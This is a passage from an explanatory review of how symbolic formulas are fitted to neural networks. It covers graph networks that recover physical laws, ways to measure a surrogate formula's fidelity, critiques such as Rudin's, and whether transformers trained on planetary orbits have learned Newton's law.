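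Researchers have since used graph networks in other fields. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a network on graphs with just two nodes and recovered from it an exact rule for updating the cells of a numerical simulation. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) looks for differential equations by fitting a formula to the interaction between two neighboring points, so the search doesn't grow with the number of neighbors.

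The parts don't always have a meaning in a theory. In *From GNNs to Symbolic Surrogates via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Delay Prediction*, Marouani, Singh and colleagues (2025) predict delays in communication networks with a graph neural network that passes messages between data flows and the links they use. They replace the parts of the neural network with formulas one at a time, testing each formula inside the full model before replacing the next part. The resulting predictor is made entirely of formulas, but there is no established theory of what a message from a flow to a link should be, so the individual formulas can't be checked against one.

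### Does the structure already contain the physics?

One objection to these results is that the researchers built the physics into the network before the search began. *Subspace Graph Physics* (Haeri, 2021) lists the assumptions of this type of graph network, including that objects interact in pairs, that their effects add together, and that the same rules apply to all of them. Lemos and colleagues added two of Newton's three laws of motion.

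They accept that their method needed these assumptions, and reply that nobody can discover a theory without making some. A more specific reply is that the structure fixes the form of the interaction but not the law. Cranmer and colleagues used the same design and, by changing only the data, obtained a 1/r force, a 1/r² force, a spring force, and a force that switches off at short distances.

This reply is correct, but the assumptions can leave little to find. In the solar system, what remains is mainly how the force depends on the distance and the two masses. Data from two planets are enough to find the dependence on distance. The Earth accelerates toward the Sun at about 0.00593 meters per second squared, and Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far away, at about 0.000219. The Earth's acceleration is therefore about 27 times Jupiter's, which is 5.2 squared, as expected if the force falls with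 the square of the distance. The network's more impressive achievement was to estimate 30 unknown masses at the same time.

The network's structure also determines which quantity the search recovers. When Cranmer and colleagues trained a network built to add up energies instead of forces on the same simulations, the search returned the potential energy of two charges, q₁·q₂/r times a constant. Both descriptions are correct, since the force is the rate at which the energy changes with position, but the researchers chose between them by choosing the network's structure. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) attributes the method's success to the "inherent interpretability" of messages as forces. That claim is too strong, because the standard network's messages matched the forces poorly.

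The method is more useful when people know the constraints but not the law. *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023) studies charged dust particles in a gas of ions and electrons. No compact and precise formula for their interaction exists, so the researchers built the known constraints into a network and trained it on experimental data. Building in too much can rule out the correct law. Ions streaming past a dust particle form a wake that affects particles downstream more than those upstream, so a network with Newton's third law built in for each pair, like the one for the solar system, could not represent the force.

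To find out how much the structure contributes, one could deliberately use a wrong one. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) studies an interaction that would suit this test, because its energy depends on three particles at once and is not a sum over pairs. For particles at the corners of a triangle with sides a, b and c and angles α, β and γ, the energy is proportional to

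(1 + 3·cos α·cos β·cos γ)/(a·b·c)³.

The researchers first confirmed that PySR could recover this law from its exact values. They then ran PySR on their network and got a formula with the right dependence on distance and angle, but also with a term, absent from the true law, that treats the three particles differently. They attribute this term to the network being only approximately symmetric.

Suppose instead that the network allowed only pair interactions and was trained only on equilateral triangles with side r. The true energy of each triangle is 11/8 divided by r⁹. A pair energy of 11/24 divided by r⁹, summed over the three pairs, gives exactly this total, so the network could predict the energies of equilateral triangles perfectly and the search could return a pair law that doesn't exist. The error would show up for three particles in a row with neighbours a distance r apart, where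 the true energy is −0.25/r⁹ but the pair law gives +0.92/r⁹.

If the control network, which has the wrong structure, predicts clearly worse than the original on varied data, the original's good predictions are evidence for its structure. If it predicts just as well, the two structures can't be told apart from the data, and a simple formula extracted from either network may reflect its design more than nature. Neither Cranmer and colleagues nor Lemos and colleagues reported a test with the wrong kind of interaction, though Cranmer and colleagues did vary the size of the messages.

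## What it means for a formula to be faithful to a network

Researchers usually support the claim that a formula matches a network with a single number, the average error between the two. This number depends on which inputs they used, so a definition of fidelity has to include the inputs. Let P be a probability distribution over inputs, which sets how often each kind of input comes up. The disagreement between the formula s and the network N over P is

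D(P) = E[(s(x) − N(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs x drawn from P. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, the usual measure is the share of inputs that the formula and the network put in different classes. The lower the disagreement, the higher the fidelity.

It helps to separate four grades of agreement:

| Grade | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | s is close to N on the inputs used to fit s | Read the error off the list of formulas |
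| In-distribution | s is close to N on new inputs from the same distribution | Draw new inputs and average the disagreement |
| Out-of-distribution | s is close to N on other kinds of input | Repeat the check with a different distribution |
| Exact | s equals N for every possible input | Prove it |

A formula can reach one grade of faithfulness and fail the next. For example, the formula for the speed of Mars whose cosine went through more than 8,000 cycles reached sampled agreement but almost certainly no higher grade.

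In-distribution agreement is easy to measure because the network can supply the output for any input. Suppose a formula and a classifier agree on 300 new inputs. If they disagreed on 1 percent of all inputs, the chance of 300 agreements in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the true disagreement rate is probably lower than 1 percent. Measuring the network's own accuracy this well would require 300 new measurements.

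A formula usually cannot match a network exactly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a formula made of smooth functions can equal it everywhere only if the network computes a single linear function.

### Symbolic metamodels

In their 2019 work on symbolic metamodels, Alaa and van der Schaar choose P explicitly. They rescale every input to run from 0 to 1 and average the squared difference evenly over the resulting box. Unlike a genetic search, their method uses Meijer G-functions, a family with adjustable parameters that includes exponentials, logarithms, cosines and many other functions as special cases. A program can therefore move gradually from one form to another by adjusting the parameters, the way it trains a network.

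The method was tested on known functions in place of networks and compared with an ordinary symbolic regression program. For e^(−3x), the metamodel was essentially e^(−2.99x), while the other program returned x² − 1.9x + 0.9. Both fit well between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 the quadratic gives 1.1, while the true value is 0.002.

For sin(x), the symbolic regression program found 0.016 + x − 0.17x². This formula accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in sin(x) between 0 and 1, but it fails soon after that:

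| x | sin(x) | 0.016 + x − 0.17x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| 0.75 | 0.682 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 1.336 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 1.486 |
| 6 | −0.279 | −0.104 |
| 10 | −0.544 | −6.984 |

If P is uniform between 0 and 1, the root mean square disagreement is 0.009. If P is uniform between 0 and 3, it is 0.54, nearly 60 times as large. The two functions cross near x = 6, so testing only a single point there could have made them wrongly appear to agree outside the range.

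Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, point out that Meijer G-functions have no familiar form at almost all parameter settings. The 2019 method also handles inputs only one or two at a time, so it cannot represent x₁·x₂·x₃. Abroshan and colleagues instead start with simple adjustable functions, such as a·e^(−bx), and use a genetic search to choose how to combine them.

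Alaa and van der Schaar also trained XGBoost, a program that adds up many decision trees, to predict which of 2,000 British breast cancer patients would die within five years. The chance that the model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived was 0.833, compared with 0.762 for the risk equation that doctors most often use. They then used their method to turn the XGBoost model into a formula, and wrote that doctors could use the accurate model without worrying that it was a black box.

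But the 0.833 is XGBoost's score, and in the main text Alaa and van der Schaar do not report how closely the formula matches XGBoost. Their choice of P is also odd for patient data, because it gives a tiny tumor that has spread to many lymph nodes the same weight as far more common combinations.

### Rudin's argument

For decisions like these, some researchers reject surrogates altogether. The best-known case against them is by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

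1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of its behavior.
2. If the second model reproduced everything that the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
3. An explanation that people use alongside a black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. People cannot tell for which ones. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time.
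5. People therefore cannot trust the explanation, and so they cannot trust the black box either.

Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read from the start. She thinks they can often do this without losing accuracy. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well.

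Rudin's argument is strongest when the black box still makes the decisions and the surrogate is used only to explain them. It is weaker in science, where researchers often want to keep the formula and drop the network, so the formula's accuracy matters more than its fidelity to the network. Rudin herself says that by "explanation" she means an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

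The fourth step is the weak point because it treats every disagreement as a failure that nobody can locate. A researcher could reply that a formula with a known and reported error is good enough for many purposes. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about F = ma, which is useful although it is "deliberately inexact". Adding terms for air resistance or relativity would make it harder to understand and, in most cases, barely more accurate.

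A bound on a formula's error can also show where the formula and the network might disagree. Suppose a network rejects a loan application when its risk score is above 0.5, and a formula for the score is never off by more than 0.02. The two can reach different decisions only when the network's score is between 0.48 and 0.52. The bank can send those applications to a person, and for all the others the formula gives the same decision as the network.

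This reply needs a bound on the largest error, but random testing only gives an average. A formula that agrees with a network on 99 percent of people could disagree with it on everyone in a group that makes up the other 1 percent. The bound must also hold for future applicants, who may differ from the people in the test.

Rudin's second objection, which she considers more important, is that a surrogate can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still use different information. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

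If the surrogate uses race and the black box does not, changing only the race in a person's record will change the surrogate's output for some records but never the black box's. The two models may therefore agree on ordinary records but disagree on some of the altered ones.

A formula can fit the data without matching what the network learned. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) shows this with synthetic data in which x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other. A formula fitted directly to the data used only x₁x₂, while a network trained on the same data used the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Both rules separate the classes.

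The original data contained no mixed inputs such as one with x₁x₂ = 1.5 and x₃x₄ = 0.1. The formula puts this input in the first class, but the network puts it in the second if its cut-off is near 2. A surrogate fitted only to the network's decisions on the original data could also put it in the first class, because the formula is consistent with all of those decisions.

### Exact surrogates and equivalent formulas

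A simpler model can sometimes match the original exactly. Vidal and Ferry list compressing a model without changing its behavior among the tasks that combinatorial optimization can handle. Combinatorial optimization searches large but finite sets of possibilities and can often prove that an answer is correct.

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are well suited to proving that a simpler rule matches a model exactly. Suppose three trees vote yes or no on an input x. One votes yes if x is above 2, another if x is above 3, and the last if x is above 5. The majority vote is yes exactly when x is above 3, so a single rule can replace all three trees. The thresholds divide the possible values of x into four intervals, and no vote changes inside an interval, so checking each interval is enough to prove the match.

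With more inputs, the thresholds divide the space into boxes, and the ensemble's output is constant in each box, so a single decision tree that separates all the boxes can match the ensemble exactly. With five inputs and ten thresholds for each, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes. Many of them may have the same output and merge, but if they don't, the exact tree is as unreadable as the ensemble. Rudin would add that an ensemble with a short exact equivalent was not a black box in the first place.

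Classifiers raise a different problem because many formulas can be equally faithful to the same network. The rule x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 makes the same decisions as √(x₁² + 2x₂²) > 1 and exp(x₁² + 2x₂²) > e. A network trained to make these decisions could compute any of these quantities internally, or a more complicated one that no short formula matches. Wetzel therefore looks for a class of equivalent functions. He counts f and g as equivalent if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some invertible function φ, so that each value determines the other.

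Equivalent functions have an easily tested property in common. The chain rule gives

∇f = φ′(g)·∇g,

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest. The two gradients therefore lie along the same line at every point, whatever φ is. Wetzel trains a classifier, removes its final activation function, and scales its gradients to length 1. He then has PySR's search engine look for a formula whose scaled gradients match.

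In one test, the true rule was x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5, and the search returned a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. The sum has a different form from the rule, but squaring and rescaling it gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the rule's left side.

Another test had the rule

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1.

The search found x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²), which has a minus sign where the true rule has a division. With a cut-off of 0, this formula makes the same decisions as the true rule, because a ratio of positive numbers is above 1 exactly when the numerator minus the denominator is above 0. Wetzel nevertheless counts the result as a failure to learn the division, and suggests that the search found an approximation.

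The ratio and the difference are not equivalent in Wetzel's sense, since 2/1 equals 4/2 but 2 − 1 does not equal 4 − 2. But the network was trained only on the class of each point, and both rules fit those classes. Even a perfect description of a classifier cannot recover a distinction missing from its training data. The network may have learned something closer to the difference, in which case the search described it correctly.

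### Surrogates on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a surrogate that agrees with a network on in-distribution inputs also agrees with it on other inputs, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their surrogates were simplified versions of networks, but the same question applies to formulas.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to close brackets correctly in strings such as ([]{}). The training strings used 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. To find the matching opening bracket, a transformer computes a list of numbers for each position and compares these lists. The researchers compressed the lists to a few numbers and checked whether the predictions changed.

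With just four numbers per list, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so someone who had studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

A different simplification, which made the network use only the best-matching position, erred in the other direction. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75 percent of the time.

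Friedman and colleagues found similar results for networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one small part of the network at a time, and the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a part that helps repeat words from earlier in the code, where agreement was 75 percent on Java and as low as 61 percent on another language. But they found no clear drop for Java code with deeper nesting, so new kinds of input do not always reduce agreement.

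Friedman and colleagues think that compression keeps the features that vary most, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These features are enough for familiar inputs, but new inputs can depend on finer details. A formula search that minimizes average error probably has the same tendency, because a term that matters only for rare inputs makes the formula longer and barely reduces the average error.

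### Local formulas: LIME and SLIME

If no short formula matches a network everywhere, one may still match it near a single input. LIME (2016), which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives as an example of a local surrogate, uses a linear model for this. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features, giving closer copies more influence on the fit. For a network that computes x², the result near x = 3 would be about 6x − 9. At x = 3.1, this gives 9.60 instead of 9.61, but at x = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

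SLIME, published in 2025, replaces the linear model with a formula from symbolic regression, so it can follow curves and interactions between features. It also uses real data points near the input x*. In the version that Tan and colleagues built into SymTorch, the search minimizes

Σ w(z)·(N(z) − s(z))² + M·Σ (N(z) − s(z))².

The first sum runs over the altered copies, with weights w(z) = exp(−|z − x*|²/σ²) that shrink with distance from x*. The second runs over the real neighbors, and M sets how much they count.

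Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight datasets, with five inputs from each. These are the results for a network that predicts California house prices:

| Input | LIME error | SLIME error | LIME R² | SLIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.30 | 0.70 | −39.59 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 18.47 | 0.19 | −74.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 9.02 | 0.22 | −6.64 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 9.40 | 0.32 | −30.12 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 11.10 | 0.40 | −31.57 | −0.18 |

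SLIME has a much smaller error every time, and Tan and colleagues report that it also did better on average on the other datasets. But for one person in a dataset about income, LIME matched the network's probabilities almost perfectly, while SLIME's estimates were far from them.

Both methods look worse when judged by R². A surrogate that always predicted the network's average output in the neighborhood would have an R² of 0. SLIME was much more faithful than LIME but still not faithful, because it did worse than this constant at three of the five inputs.

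LIME's scores are so low that they suggest a flaw in the comparison. A linear model can be a constant, so one fitted to a neighborhood should have an R² close to 0 there at worst. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably fitted it to a wider neighborhood than the one they tested it on. If so, the table partly measures the difference between two choices of P. A fairer test would fit both methods to the same points.

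### When the formula predicts better than the network

The halo formula predicted dense regions better than its network did. Tan and colleagues found another example in the Lorenz system, three equations that a meteorologist devised as a simple model of moving air:

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − 2.7z.

The dots stand for rates of change. The system is chaotic, so two paths that start almost together soon separate.

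The researchers simulated one long path and made ten variables from random weighted sums of the original three. Their network predicted the rates of change of all ten. It first reduced the ten variables to three numbers, then computed the rates of change of those three with a small ReLU network, and then converted those rates into rates for all ten. PySR fitted a formula to each of the ReLU network's three outputs, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

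On the second half of the path, which the researchers had kept out of training, the network's mean squared error was 8.18. Replacing the ReLU network with the formulas raised it to 15.65. Both errors are small compared with the variance of 8,631, but the error with the formulas was nearly twice as large.

Tan and colleagues then simulated 200 new paths from random starting points. The formulas had a much lower average error on these paths than the network did. The researchers suggest that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited the one path in its training data.

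The form of the equations is another reason. The most complicated terms in the Lorenz equations are products of two variables, and this remains true after any mixing of the variables by weighted sums. The formulas had the same form, apart from a few small terms with three factors. Away from the training path, the true rates grow quadratically, while a ReLU network extrapolates linearly. The search could use only sums and products, so its inductive bias happened to suit this system.

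The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain. The comparison uses averages over the 200 paths, so a few paths on which the network made very large errors could account for much of the difference. Comparing the median errors would show whether they do.

In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) report a similar tendency in their program SRNet, which fits a formula to every layer of a network. They compared it with LIME over a range five times as wide as the training range. LIME stayed closest to the network, as expected, because it fits a new local model around each input it explains. SRNet's formulas diverged from the network and, according to Luo and colleagues, tended toward the true function. The researchers propose using such a formula to judge where a network is wrong.

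One of their own examples shows the risk. The true function was 2·sin(x)·cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1, and the formula for the network was

1.69·sin(x) − 0.01·y + 0.002.

The formula omits the cosine and in effect replaces it with its average: between −1 and 1, cos(y) averages 0.84, and twice that is 1.68. This works tolerably well inside the training range. At y = 3, which is within the wider range, cos(y) is −0.99 and the formula has the wrong sign. Using the formula to correct the network there could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A departure from the network counts as an improvement only if separate evidence about the true function supports it.

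### Putting the formula in the network's place

When a formula describes only one part of a network, one can replace that part with the formula and measure how much worse the whole network performs. This is a stricter test than comparing the formula's outputs with the part's, because it accounts for how each error affects the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies one of those outputs by 100, an error of 0.01 in that output becomes an error of 1. The original error could easily go unnoticed in an average over all outputs.

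In this test, replacing the ReLU network with the Lorenz formulas raised the error from 8.18 to 15.65. Tan and colleagues then retrained the layers before and after the formulas, which lowered the error to 12.66. Retraining helps make a good predictor, but it weakens the test of fidelity because the rest of the network can adapt to the formulas' mistakes.

They also tried substitution on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block that turns 1,536 numbers into another 1,536, far too many for a formula search. So they used principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the combinations that vary most, to compress the block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs.

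To measure the damage they used perplexity, which is

exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79, so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 11 equally likely options. These are the increases after three kinds of change:

| Change | 1 layer | 4 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers |
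|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the block | 0.565 | 3.815 | 9.262 | 40.816 |
| Keep the block but compress its input and output | 0.451 | 2.955 | 10.059 | 58.727 |
| Compress and replace the block with formulas | 0.444 | 2.547 | 6.375 | 19.723 |

Replacing one block with formulas raised perplexity by 0.444, which lowers the typical probability of the right word by about 4 percent. Compression alone raised perplexity by the same amount, so the formulas added no further loss. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression is the main source of loss.

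They also describe the loss in performance from compression and from the formulas as nearly identical in most cases, but in their results this holds only up to three layers. Beyond that, the formulas did better than the original blocks when both were given the same compressed numbers, just as the copy outperformed what it was copying in the Lorenz system.

Deleting the block altogether caused a performance loss of only 0.565 (top row), compared with 0.444 when formulas replaced it, so the formulas recovered about a fifth of what the block contributed. The loss after substitution was small mainly because the block contributed little. A small loss after substitution is therefore weak evidence of fidelity unless one also knows the loss from deletion. With ten layers replaced, the formulas recovered about half of the loss from deletion, but perplexity still almost tripled.

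The choice of layers also matters. Tan and colleagues measured how much replacing each layer separately raised the perplexity, then replaced the ten layers with the smallest increases. For 25 of the 28 layers, the increase was between 0.44 and 1.26. In the second layer, compression alone raised the perplexity by 4.8, and the formulas raised it by 1,982. The formulas failed completely in this layer, so it was not among the ten.

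## What a formula shows about what the network has learned

When a short formula matches a network's outputs, researchers often conclude that the network has learned the law in the formula. That conclusion can mean three different things:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Function | The network's outputs are the ones that the formula gives |
| Mechanism | The network gets its outputs by calculating the quantities in the formula |
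| Transfer | The network would use the law when it learns a new task |

A formula can match a network's outputs without showing how the network calculates them. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives an example. Suppose y is always the same multiple of x, and a network has to predict y₂ from x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5. It could divide 6 by 2 and multiply the result by 5, or divide 5 by 2 and multiply the result by 6. Both methods give 15, and the formula y₂ = y₁·x₂/x₁ matches both for all inputs. But only a network that divides 6 by 2 calculates the multiple, 3, which helps if the network is later trained to output it.

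To get from a fitted formula to a learned law, one needs these premises:

1. The formula closely matches the network's outputs, including outputs that the search did not use.
2. The outputs reflect the network's original training. If researchers trained the network further to get them, the formula describes the retrained network. The function claim needs both this and the close match.
3. The network calculates the formula's quantities, and its outputs depend on them. The mechanism claim needs this.
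4. The network would draw on the same quantities in a new task. The transfer claim needs this.

Fidelity measures test only the match in outputs.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star, with 20 billion tokens (items in a sequence) in total. Each system had up to ten planets and a star with 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The sequences contained positions but no masses or forces. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bins.

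The network's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. A planet moves little between observations, so even repeating its last position would give an R² of about 0.998, according to Vafa and colleagues' error figures. Compared with repeating the last position, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on a planet, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the others.

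To see what law the predictions followed, they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and ran PySR on its predictions for other systems. The search had r and both masses as inputs. It could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, so Newton's law was within reach. They ran it on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

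| Sample | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

A control experiment replaced the network with an "oracle" that is given the true masses, positions and velocities. For each new point, the oracle finds the two most similar points in the training data and predicts from their forces. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search settings and sample size were adequate.

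Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, instead of one universal law.

### What the five formulas describe

The formulas show that the search failed to find Newton's law in the fine-tuned network's predictions, but they are weak evidence that the network follows five other laws. All five samples are random draws from the same set of predictions, so a short formula that fitted those predictions well should have fitted every sample. When no formula fits well, small differences between samples can decide which poor formula the search selects.

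The formulas look like poor fits. In the simulations, the planets' masses range from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. If the search used the same units, 2.19·m₁ is always close to zero, and the formula for sample 2 equals 0.5403 for every planet. The formulas for samples 3 and 4 take the sine of a number that ranges from hundreds or thousands into the millions, so the sine is practically random. The formula for sample 1 divides by 1/r + m₂, so the force it gives tends to grow with distance.

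Vafa and colleagues do not report how closely the formulas fit the network's predictions. This matters because a strange formula that fits closely shows that the network computes something strange, while one that fits poorly shows only that the search failed to find a good short description. One could tell which is the case by testing each formula on the other four samples and measuring how far the network's predictions are from Newton's law.

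The task was also harder for the network than for the oracle. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varies by a factor of 10,000, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true forces from each test system in the training data. Someone who knows Newton's law could use these to calculate the other forces. For example, if the force is 8 units at 2 AU, it is 2 units at 4 AU. But the network had to store such values for 1,000 systems during fine-tuning and retrieve the right ones later, whereas the oracle received the masses.

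Two other results do not have this problem. In the solar system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest force in each sequence was 1, which removes the planet's mass. The predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Both bodies then move visibly around their common center, so the masses can be inferred from their positions. The search returned m₁·e^(−r), which at least grows with one mass and falls with distance. But between 10 and 20 AU this formula falls by a factor of 22,000, while the true force falls by a factor of 4.

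### The inductive bias probe

In their broader test, the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues fine-tune copies of a network on many small invented tasks and look at what the copies predict for cases the training examples don't cover. This test does not use formulas.

One of their examples is a walk along a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step right (R), a step left (L) or a pause (P). The sequences R-R-L and P-R both end at position 2. For each invented task, the researchers randomly label every position 0 or 1 and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences. A network that tracks the position should give R-R-L and P-R the same label in every task, even if it was trained on neither sequence.

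The probe has two scores, each 1 for perfect behavior and 0 for guessing. One measures how consistently the copies answer sequences that end at the same position. The other measures how well they distinguish sequences that end at different positions. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 is perfectly consistent but distinguishes nothing.

The transformer's top prediction for the next step was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for distinguishing positions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

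Results from the board game Othello suggest a reason for the low scores. Networks trained on Othello games tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This is enough to predict legal moves, which is all the original training rewarded.

For orbits, the hidden state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 tasks whose output was a random weighted sum of these numbers. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. This is better evidence against the transfer claim than the five formulas, because it covers many tasks and does not depend on a formula search.

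A network with a low score can still have learned something that transfers to another task. On Othello, the trained transformer was no more consistent than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71). But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which color had more tiles on the board, the trained network was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent.

They also tried three leading language models of mid-2025, giving them a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other 440 were poor. Newer models might do better.

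### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and added a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Researchers fit the weights to predict some quantity, here the force, without changing the network.

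They tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of the network's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Much of the information about the force was therefore easy to read from the network before fine-tuning. Afterward, the activations in the deeper layers hardly resembled the original ones, and the planet's speed and distance had become harder to read from them.

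Internò and colleagues blame narrow training data, because every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set has the same mass. This explanation is consistent with the solar system test, which has only one star, but not with Vafa and colleagues' description of the 9,000 simulated systems, whose stars varied in mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly, and a linear probe for the energy had an average error of 140 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, the error was 18 percent. A formula fitted to a fine-tuned network can therefore omit something the original network had learned or include something learned only during fine-tuning.

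Internò and colleagues also ran a formula search on the linear probe's outputs for the force. They summarize the result as

F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²,

where P is a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. They say that this recovers the inverse-square law, which is too generous. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses, while this formula adds a separate term. The researchers had also fitted the probe to true forces, so part of the 1/r² may come from the probe's own training. The weak result for the input positions makes it unlikely that all of it does.

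The two groups' results are compatible because they concern different claims. Internò and colleagues show that the force could be read from the network, which is necessary but not sufficient for the mechanism claim. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network's knowledge transfers to a new task. If training a network to output forces erases what it had encoded about them, the network is not applying that knowledge to the new task, at least with this kind of fine-tuning.

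### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton: Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design and made three changes.

They began by replacing the bins with continuous coordinates. A network given 7,000 bins has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In Vafa and colleagues' released network, a linear probe recovered the bins' true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network without accurate positions can hardly calculate accurate distances, let alone forces.

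Continuous coordinates cause a new problem, because small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as inputs. Simulated planets soon fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong positions.

With these two changes, the network predicted better than one with bins, but it still did not represent forces accurately. The final change shortened the attention window, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to 2.

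Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network also has the force. Without a force, the planet would repeat its last step. The force bends the path, so that

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt².

For example, suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step Δt of 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations. Its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one was (0.9801, −0.1987). Repeating the last step would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration of −1 in the x direction subtracts 0.04 from the x coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

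With 100 positions, the network can do something else. It can fit an ellipse to the past path and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantities, and these are the approximate values of R²:

| Attention window | Force | Size and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

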